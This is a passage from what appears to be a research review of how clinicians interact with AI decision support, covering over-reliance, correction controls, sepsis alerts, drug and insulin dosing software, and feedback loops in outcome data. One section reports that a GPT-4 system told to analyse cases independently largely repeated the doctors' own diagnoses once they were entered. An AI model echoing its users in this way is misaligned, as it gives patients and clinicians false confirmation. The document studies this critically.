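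Radiologists who received a list of alternatives were the most likely to adopt GPT-4's wrong first choice, even though a list invites the doctor to consider other possibilities. This comparison is based on very few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 in each format, and not always the same ones. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided.

Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with a list, though a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer, which only weakly supports Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion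 that explaining the reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

### Trusting an output after adjusting it

Furby and colleagues report that making changes raised clinicians' trust in the dermatology model, but the rise they found is not evidence of greater trust. They measured trust by how often a clinician's diagnosis matched the model's. On the 32 occasions when a clinician moved a slider, the clinician agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time and with its final diagnosis equally often. The reported rise, to 78.1%, comes from counting agreement with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. There were only two possible diagnoses, so a clinician whose change flipped the model's answer was counted as agreeing whichever one they chose.

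On the other 88 occasions, when clinicians didn't move the sliders, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. Furby and colleagues consider this over-trust, because the model was right about only 70% of the photographs. But clinicians probably moved the sliders when they already disagreed with the model, which would leave the cases where they agreed among these 88.

The clinicians still showed some sign of being influenced by the model. They agreed with its original diagnosis 77.5% of the time. They were right 78.3% of the time overall, and if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time. The other likely explanation is that the same photographs were hard for both the clinicians and the model.

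The Blackjack results are a little stronger. On the moves where players made corrections, they agreed with the original advice 76.7% of the time and with the final advice 83.3% of the time. But a player who has fixed a misread card has good reason to follow the new advice. To test whether adjusting an output inflates trust in it, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong output, let only one group reach it by adjusting the model, and compare how many in each group accepted it. Neither study by Furby and colleagues did this.

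### When the model repeats the clinician's mistake

The radiologist's own description is one of the inputs to IBUS. In one patient with cancer, deleting the word "indistinct" from the lesion's description lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 74 percentage points. A radiologist who overlooked an indistinct margin could therefore be reassured by a low probability that was largely the result of her own oversight. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened.

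Language models can also echo clinicians. Lopez and colleagues found this with scripted opinions, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) observed it with doctors' real opinions in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The trial randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4 in one of two ways. Some read its analysis of a case before answering. The others answered first, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case.

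The system's instructions called for an independent analysis whether or not the model had received the doctor's three initial diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

Agreement of this kind gives a doctor very little evidence that her diagnosis is right. Suppose she is 70% sure of it. If an independent model would name that diagnosis 90% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, the model's agreement multiplies her odds by nine and should make her about 95% sure. A model that lists whatever she enters would agree just as often if she were wrong, so she should stay at 70%.

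The doctors may not have made that distinction. Among those who answered first, 97% said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, compared with 96% of those who read its analysis first. This evidence is indirect, because the trial didn't examine whether doctors held on to a wrong diagnosis more firmly after the model had repeated it.

A direct test needs a record of what the clinician believed before seeing the AI's output. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) collected one in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* by having pathology staff estimate the share of tumour cells in an image, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate. But the AI in that study made its own errors, which matched a person's only by coincidence. Matching errors are expected when a clinician enters a false finding into a model that depends on it.

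### Rejecting good advice and losing skill

People also ignore correct advice from models. The accurate Blackjack model recommended the best move about 99% of the time, but players agreed with it only about 80% of the time. IBUS alone identified 84.6% of the cancers. Radiologists identified 67.9% without it and 74.0% with it, which closed only about a third of the gap. They may have had good reason not to follow IBUS more often, because most of them were better than it at recognising harmless lesions.

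*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others reported clinicians dismissing alerts or distrusting the AI. In some of these, trust collapsed after clinicians saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. The doctor who found the false digestive disease in AICare's summary reacted similarly. Being able to correct the error might have given her an alternative to dismissing the system, but Zhu and colleagues couldn't test that.

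The same experiments provide little evidence about loss of skill, which is a separate harm from accepting one wrong answer. A doctor who accepts only good advice might still gradually forget how to manage without the model. Zhu and colleagues warn that junior clinicians could lose the habit of checking, but each of their sessions lasted little more than an hour. A proper test would measure clinicians' unaided accuracy before and after months of using a model, and compare the change with that of colleagues who hadn't used it.

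Correction controls could strengthen or weaken clinicians' skills. A radiologist who checks every finding the model infers gets regular practice at judging margins and shapes, but one who checks only the findings that the software highlights may get less practice than she would without a model.

### Testing the proposed remedies

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's analysis did not score higher than those who read the analysis first, although answering first should make clinicians harder to mislead. The doctors who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after reading the analysis, while those who read it first scored 85%. The overall difference wasn't significant (p = 0.22), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who read the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026).

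Recording a judgement first may still be useful. The AI scored 87% on its own, so its influence usually helped, and the trial didn't report separately on the cases where it was wrong. The procedure also involved pasting the doctor's answers into the system, which made the AI's analysis less independent. It would be better to withhold the clinician's judgement from the model until the model has produced its own. RiskFix's optional prompt for the clinician's own assessment could work this way.

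**Showing uncertainty.** The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other language models and shown as a number and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

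The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so its results can't show which helped. The warnings also came from outside ChatGPT. A model's own uncertainty estimate may offer less protection. For example, SepsisLab's band offers less when it narrows around a false measurement. Outside models have a similar weakness if they use data from the same chart. If they all received the pneumonia patient's false lactate of 6.1, they might well all predict that sepsis was likely, and the light would be green.

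*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining a model's advice doesn't consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice. That fits Spitzer and colleagues' results, where each diagnosis on the list came with a short justification, but when the first choice was wrong, radiologists still adopted it most of the time.

None of these trials tested requiring clinicians to give a reason for a change. A short reason would help whoever maintains the model, as a comment in RiskFix can. It would also separate corrections from exploration, because few people would bother to justify a what-if edit. But the extra work could discourage good corrections too. Five of the 12 dermatology clinicians never used a slider even without having to explain their changes, so a trial would have to count the good corrections lost as well as the bad ones prevented.

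**Displaying the prediction before and after a change.** RetainVis draws the new risk curve over the old one, and Furby and colleagues' software updated the diagnosis whenever a clinician moved a slider. Every clinician in their study had this feature, so there was no comparison group. The display at least lets clinicians see when a correction has made no difference, which happened often in that study, but it also lets them keep moving sliders until the prediction matches their own opinion. To find out which effect matters more, researchers could give clinicians some cases where the model's finding is wrong and others where it is right but looks wrong, and record whether seeing the new prediction leads them to withdraw or keep their mistaken changes.

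## Interactive decision support in hospitals and how its effect is measured

Some hospitals use software that updates its output each time clinicians enter new information during a patient's stay. Well-studied examples include the TREWS sepsis system, programs that calculate drug doses from measured blood levels, and programs that calculate insulin doses. Studies of all three have measured only the whole system's effect on patient outcomes, so they don't show how much the ability to correct the model contributed.

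### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts doctors to hospital patients who may have sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the page a doctor sees when she opens an alert. It lists the values the model used and puts a star beside the most important ones. The software identifies these by replacing each value with the population average and measuring how much the predicted risk changes, which is an automatic what-if edit. The doctor can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives.

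None of these buttons changes a value. If the page for the pneumonia patient showed a starred lactate of 6.1, her doctor might spot the mistake there but would have to fix it in the record. Dismissing the alert may not affect the next score either. The interview study describes a method that "learns from provider behavior over time", but this could simply mean training on many patients' records. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) does not include the doctor's answer in its list of the model's inputs, which are laboratory results, vital signs, notes, and the patient's history of illness, procedures and medicines other than antibiotics.

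A clinician's response that affects only the alerts can still do harm. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute sepsis alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled this for Epic's sepsis model, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, led to muting that blocked later, useful alerts.

Henry, Adams and colleagues studied 469,419 visits to five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients who met the researchers' criteria for sepsis, and clinicians answered 89% of all alerts. The table compares the clinicians' answers with the sepsis criteria. The second row and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

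| Clinician's answer | Met the sepsis criteria | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Not confirmed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Only about half of the confirmed patients met the criteria. Some mismatches may not be mistakes, because the doctor judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, while the researchers looked back over the whole visit. The criteria can also be wrong.

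Among patients with sepsis, doctors ordered antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner when someone had confirmed the alert within three hours. But a doctor who already suspects sepsis is likely to both confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, so confirming the alert may have contributed little to the difference.

The main evidence on survival has the same problem. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomise patients or hospitals, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a trial. Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who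 were severely ill or lacked the usual symptoms. Those patients may have been more likely to die anyway, and adjustment can remove only the differences that the record captures.

Bayesian Health, a company that one of the TREWS researchers founded, sells a sepsis system under a licence from Johns Hopkins. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the system in April 2026. According to the FDA's published summary (2026), it flagged 79.4% of 233 hospital visits with sepsis within 24 hours of onset (confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). This missed the company's target of an interval entirely above 80%. Of the system's 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct. The FDA based its clearance on the system's overall performance.

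The company also tested the algorithm by slightly altering its inputs and removing some of them. This is close to testing the effect of a mistyped lactate value, but the summary gives no results for these tests and doesn't mention any test of a correction made partway through a stay.

### Bayesian drug dosing

Dosing software has a much clearer link between what a clinician enters and what the model does next. It starts with estimates of how a typical patient's body handles a drug, then revises them when the laboratory measures the drug in this patient's blood. *What Are the Current Approaches to Optimising Antimicrobial Dosing* explains that the revised estimates make later dose recommendations more accurate. A clinician can change the next recommendation by correcting a measured level or any other input. *From Intelligent Operating Room to Smart ICU* lists the other inputs as the patient's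 characteristics, past doses and, for patients on kidney replacement therapy, the machine's settings.

In an invented example, a patient receives an antibiotic by continuous infusion at 250 mg per hour. A typical patient clears the drug from 10 litres of blood an hour, so the expected level is 250/10 = 25 mg/L, which is also the target. The laboratory reports 50 mg/L, which would mean a clearance of only 5. If the software gives the measurement four times as much weight as the typical value (on a logarithmic scale), its new estimate is

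10^0.2 × 5^0.8 ≈ 5.7 litres per hour

and it recommends 25 × 5.7, or about 144 mg per hour. The weight of 0.8 does the same job as K in the one-number model.

Suppose instead that a nurse had drawn the blood from the line delivering the drug, and the true level was 25 mg/L. At the new dose, the level falls to about 14 mg/L, well below the target. The next sample is accurate and implies a clearance of 10, but the software still has the false level. It weighs both samples equally, estimates a clearance of 7.3, and recommends 184 mg per hour, which is 26% too low. If someone deletes the false level and the software recalculates from the full history, the recommendation immediately returns to 250 mg per hour.

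A wrong sampling time can do as much damage as a wrong drug level. If the body removes half of a drug every two hours and the nurse took the sample an hour before the recorded time, the measured level will be 41% higher than the true level at the recorded time. The software would then underestimate how quickly the patient clears the drug, even though the laboratory made no mistake.

Most of the evidence concerns the antibiotic vancomycin. Alghamdi (2026), in *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, found 15 studies of Bayesian dosing software in ordinary care, 11 of them on vancomycin. Some tests of the software's predictions have been very small. *The Current Status and Future Perspectives of Beta-Lactam Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* describes one in which software used measured drug levels in eight patients to estimate the dose they had been given.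 The estimates averaged 4.02 g, and the real dose was 4.00 g. This is encouraging, but the average could also be that close if the estimates were too high for some patients and too low for others.

The strongest study is a randomised trial in eight Dutch hospitals. *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients* (Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues, 2023) describes how intensive-care patients received either standard doses or doses that the researchers adjusted using measured drug levels and a model. The trial's full report, published in 2022, covers 388 patients. Those with adjusted doses spent a median of 10 days in intensive care, against 8 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the third day, 59.5% of the adjusted group and 60.4% of the standard group had reached the target drug level.

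So the whole package improved neither drug levels nor recovery. Deleting a false level may still help, but the trial could not detect that benefit, because such errors may have affected only a few patients and everyone in the adjusted group had the same software.

### Computerised insulin dosing

Intensive-care patients often have high blood glucose, and nurses adjust their insulin every hour or so. Glucommander, one of the best-known programs for this, originally used a simple formula:

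insulin (units per hour) = m × (glucose − 60)

Glucose is in mg/dL, and m is a multiplier that usually starts at 0.02. The program raises m if the patient's glucose stays too high and lowers m if glucose drops too low, so m represents the patient's state as a single number. The nurse supplies each glucose reading, which directly affects the next dose.

A mistyped reading can therefore affect the next dose as well as the current one. Suppose the true glucose is 160 and the nurse types 260. The program recommends 4 units per hour instead of 2. If it also raises m to 0.03, then an accurate reading of 150 an hour later leads to 2.7 units instead of 1.8. Deleting the 260 won't correct the later dose unless the program also recalculates m. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose.

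The largest trial of a computerised insulin program, TGC-fast (2023), randomly assigned 9,230 intensive-care patients in Belgium to two groups. In the first, nurses used the program LOGIC-Insulin to help keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. In the second, they gave insulin only when glucose rose above 215 mg/dL. Glucose was much lower in the first group, but both groups spent the same time in intensive care. After 90 days, 10.5% of the first group and 10.1% of the second had died. Severe low glucose was slightly more common in the first group (1.0% against 0.7%).

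TGC-fast compared two glucose targets, so it can't show whether the program was better than a nurse working without one. A smaller trial, LOGIC-2 (2017), is more useful for that comparison because all 1,550 patients had the same target. The program kept glucose closer to the target than experienced nurses did, without causing more episodes of low glucose. But nurses in the program group always had the full program, so neither trial isolated the effect of correcting a reading.

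### When treatment makes a correct forecast look wrong

With all three systems, clinicians act on the predictions, and their actions change the outcomes that researchers use to score those predictions. A better-designed study of corrections would still face this problem.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a risk of 40%, and 40 would develop low blood pressure without further treatment. Doctors see the forecasts and give fluids and steroids, which prevent 20 cases. Only 20 patients then develop low blood pressure, so the correct forecast of 40% looks twice as high as it should be.

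Treatment also makes the model's ranking of patients look worse. If another 100 untreated patients with a correct forecast of 10% are added, the AUROC is 0.70 when the high-risk group is also untreated and 0.60 when doctors prevent half the cases in that group. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

Recalibrating the model on these results would make things worse, because the model would learn to predict a 20% risk for patients like the first 100. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and 40 in every 100 would again develop low blood pressure.

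The same problem could affect Bayesian Health's plan for monitoring its sepsis system after sale. The company will track how often flags are correct and investigate any decline. A decline might mean that the model has deteriorated, or that doctors are treating infections early enough to prevent organ damage. The FDA's summary doesn't explain how the company would distinguish between the two.

### When a forecast makes itself true

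A prediction can also lead to care that brings about the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of a patient whose lungs have failed. Suppose a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't receive ECMO, and nearly all of them die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of these patients, but the hospital's records wouldn't show it because none of them received the treatment.

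A mistaken correction could become self-fulfilling in the same way. Suppose the model gives a patient a 12% chance of survival, and a doctor wrongly changes a finding, which lowers the figure to 9%. The patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. Anyone who later compared the two predictions with the outcome would conclude that the doctor's change had made the model more accurate.

The outcome in this example is easy to define. Sepsis is harder to define because the doctor's suspicion can influence the diagnosis as well as the treatment, so a prediction may affect whether the patient counts as a case.

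### Risk under a stated treatment

Both problems arise because an ordinary risk score depends on treatments the patient hasn't had yet. Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, cite a model that rated people with pneumonia as less likely to die if they also had asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, not because asthma is protective. A doctor who treated such a patient less because of the low score would take away the care that had kept the risk low.

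Loreaux and colleagues trained a model on 18,335 intensive-care stays to predict 13 treatments as well as death. Two men in their eighties had similarly low risks of death after heart surgery, but the model predicted that one would need far more blood, fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure. A doctor who saw those predictions would know what the low risk depends on, but not what would happen if she withheld the treatments. The researchers hadn't yet tested the display with clinicians.

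A different approach is to state the treatment as part of the prediction. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Based Decision Making*, set out how to do this when doctors can reconsider a decision repeatedly, as they do during labour when choosing between a vaginal birth and a caesarean. At time k, the quantity to predict is

Pr[Yₕ(a) = 1 | X₀ … Xₖ, A₀ … Aₖ₋₁, Yₖ = 0]

Yₕ(a) is whether the outcome has happened by time h if the patient receives treatment plan a from now on. The X values are her findings so far, the A values are the treatments she has already had, and Yₖ = 0 means the outcome hasn't happened yet. For the sepsis patients above, one such risk is the risk of low blood pressure within six hours if nobody gives more fluids. For the first 100 patients, this risk would be 40%, compared with 20% with immediate treatment.

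This notation also separates corrections from treatments. Replacing a false lactate value changes an X, and correcting the record of a drug that a nurse charted but never gave changes an A, while deciding to give fluids changes a. Luijken and colleagues recommend thinking about how long to hold the plan fixed, since a model that runs every hour can be built without assuming that a decision made now will last for days.

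Estimating these risks is hard because, unless the data come from a randomised trial, researchers must assume they have accounted for every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others, including unrecorded reasons. Balcarcel and colleagues note that this assumption may not hold, or may hold in one hospital but not another.

### Counting a treatment twice

Follow-up visits create another problem, because by then treatment has already changed some of the measurements. For example, a man might have a blood pressure of 160 at his first visit and a 20% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. A drug that lowers blood pressure would cut that risk by a quarter, to 15%.

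A year later, the drug has lowered his blood pressure to 140, and the risk model calculates a 15% risk from the new reading. If the software applies the drug's benefit again because he is still taking it, the result is 15% × 0.75, or about 11%. This counts the benefit twice, once through his lower blood pressure and once through the drug.

One solution is to keep using the blood pressure he would have without the drug. From 160, the model calculates 20%, then subtracts the drug's benefit once to reach 15%. The prediction then depends heavily on the reading from the first visit. If the 160 came from a wrong-sized cuff, the error will enter every later prediction, much like the wrong age in the one-number model, and correcting the latest reading won't help. The untreated value can also go out of date, since his blood pressure might have risen to 170 by now without the drug.

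Another solution is to include past treatments in the model, as Luijken and colleagues' formula does. A model trained on both treated and untreated patients can then predict differently for a patient whose reading is 140 on the drug than for one whose reading is 140 without it.

Clinicians notice when a score lacks this information. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed 15 nurses and doctors in Brisbane who used a warning score based on a single set of vital signs. The score did not account for treatment, although staff treating septic shock expect blood pressure to stay low for another four to eight hours. Because the low reading is accurate, the clinician needs a way to add the treatment rather than correct the reading.

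### Running corrected and uncorrected copies

The most direct way to study a correction is to run two copies of the model on the same patients. When a clinician corrects a value, one copy receives the correction and the other keeps the original, while both continue to receive everything else in the record. The SepsisLab study also compared predictions on the same patients, but it used simulated additions to old records.

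Pairing the copies removes all differences between patients, and the gap between the two predictions shows how far each correction's effect reaches and how long it lasts. Researchers should report results separately for patients who had corrections. If only one patient in 50 has a correction, even a large improvement will almost vanish in an average over all patients.

Treatment makes it harder to find out which copy was more accurate. Suppose doctors correct falsely reassuring results for 100 patients. The corrected copy predicts a 40% risk of low blood pressure, which is the true risk without further treatment, and the uncorrected copy predicts 20%. The table shows each copy's average squared error, where lower is better.

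| | Corrected copy (40%) | Uncorrected copy (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment, 40 cases | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Treatment prevents 20 cases | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The corrected copy does better, as it should, if doctors don't treat these patients. But if they act on what they have found, the uncorrected copy appears more accurate, and the study would count 100 good corrections as harmful because they led to better care.

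Hiding both copies from the staff doesn't solve this, because the doctor who found the error knows the true value and will treat the patient accordingly. Her treatment and any tests she orders then become inputs to both copies. The uncorrected copy therefore doesn't show what the model would have predicted if nobody had found the error.

Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring predictions over a short period, before treatment takes effect, or by comparing the copies on a measurement that treatment hardly affects. Excluding everyone whose treatment changed is riskier, because the patients who remain tend to be those for whom the correction mattered least. Models that predict risk under a stated treatment could help if their assumptions hold.

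### Randomising the correction control

To find out whether corrections improve care, researchers need to compare patients whose clinicians can correct the model with patients whose clinicians can't. Both groups should have the same model. Otherwise the trial would measure the benefit of the whole system, as the dosing and insulin trials did.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend evaluating models by randomising whole wards, hospitals or teams. This also makes sense for a correction control, because a doctor who has used it on one patient may become more suspicious of the model's findings for the next, even if that patient is in the group without it. The analysis should include every patient in each group, whether or not anyone used the control, because comparing users with non-users would repeat the weakness of the TREWS studies.

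Clinicians in both groups would need to be able to correct the record, because no hospital could ethically leave known errors in the charts of half its patients. The trial could instead randomise how the software uses a correction. In one group, it would rerun the model from the time of the error, and in the other it would use the corrected value only from the next update. For a concept bottleneck model, the trial could randomise whether clinicians can change the findings the model infers.

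Deaths would be an impractical main outcome for a trial. Suppose the model makes an error that matters for 5% of patients, and correcting it lowers their death rate from 12% to 10%. The death rate across all patients would then fall by only 0.1 percentage points. With an overall death rate of about 10%, a trial would need roughly 1.4 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomised whole wards.

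A more realistic outcome to measure would be unnecessary antibiotic use, or time to necessary treatment, among patients whose records contained an error. An independent team would have to look for errors in the same way in both groups, because clinicians with a correction control might search harder and find more. Researchers should also count wrong corrections and report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, as in the over-reliance trials.

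Balcarcel and colleagues warn that planning, running and publishing even a trial of this size can take years, by which time the hospital's patients and treatments may have changed and the model may need recalibrating.

### Keeping a record of every edit

Both kinds of study depend on a complete record of what clinicians changed. For the pneumonia patient, the software should keep the original lactate of 6.1, the new value of 1.6, and the name of the person who changed it. It should also keep the time the result entered the record (14:20) and the time the doctor corrected it (17:30).

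Without the original value, researchers can't run the uncorrected copy, and nobody can reverse the edit if it turns out to be wrong. The original value also helps explain her care. If a doctor started antibiotics at 15:10 because of the false 6.1, a chart that showed only the 1.6 would make that decision look careless. Recording the name of whoever made each correction lets researchers check how often each person is right and for which findings, and distinguish a laboratory's correction from a doctor's guess or an automatic update.

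The time of the edit matters most when developers retrain the model. If the training data show a lactate of 1.6 at 14:20, the model learns from a value that nobody had until 17:30. It will probably look more accurate in tests on these corrected records than it will on a ward, where errors are corrected hours after they appear. The model may also learn that doctors give antibiotics to patients with normal lactate, because the reason for the treatment is no longer in the data.

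Clinicians' judgements can do more harm if developers treat them as established diagnoses. If a developer retrained a sepsis model using clinicians' answers to TREWS alerts as diagnoses, about 5,300 confirmed patients would be labelled as having sepsis although they didn't meet the researchers' criteria, and about 2,200 others would be labelled as free of it although they did. Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients who were younger or lacked key symptoms, and alerts that came in the evening or at night. The retrained model could therefore learn to give lower risks to patients with unusual symptoms. It would then raise fewer alerts for them and doctors would miss more of their infections, so the next set of training data would seem to confirm that such patients rarely have sepsis.

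As with lactate, a clinician's suspicion can reach the model through the tests she orders. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that Epic's sepsis model identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but only 53% when the researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the bloodstream. If an alert prompts the order and the order raises the next score, the higher score will look like new evidence of sepsis even though it only reflects the doctor's response to the alert. Developers can check for this only if the record shows whether each order came before or after an alert.
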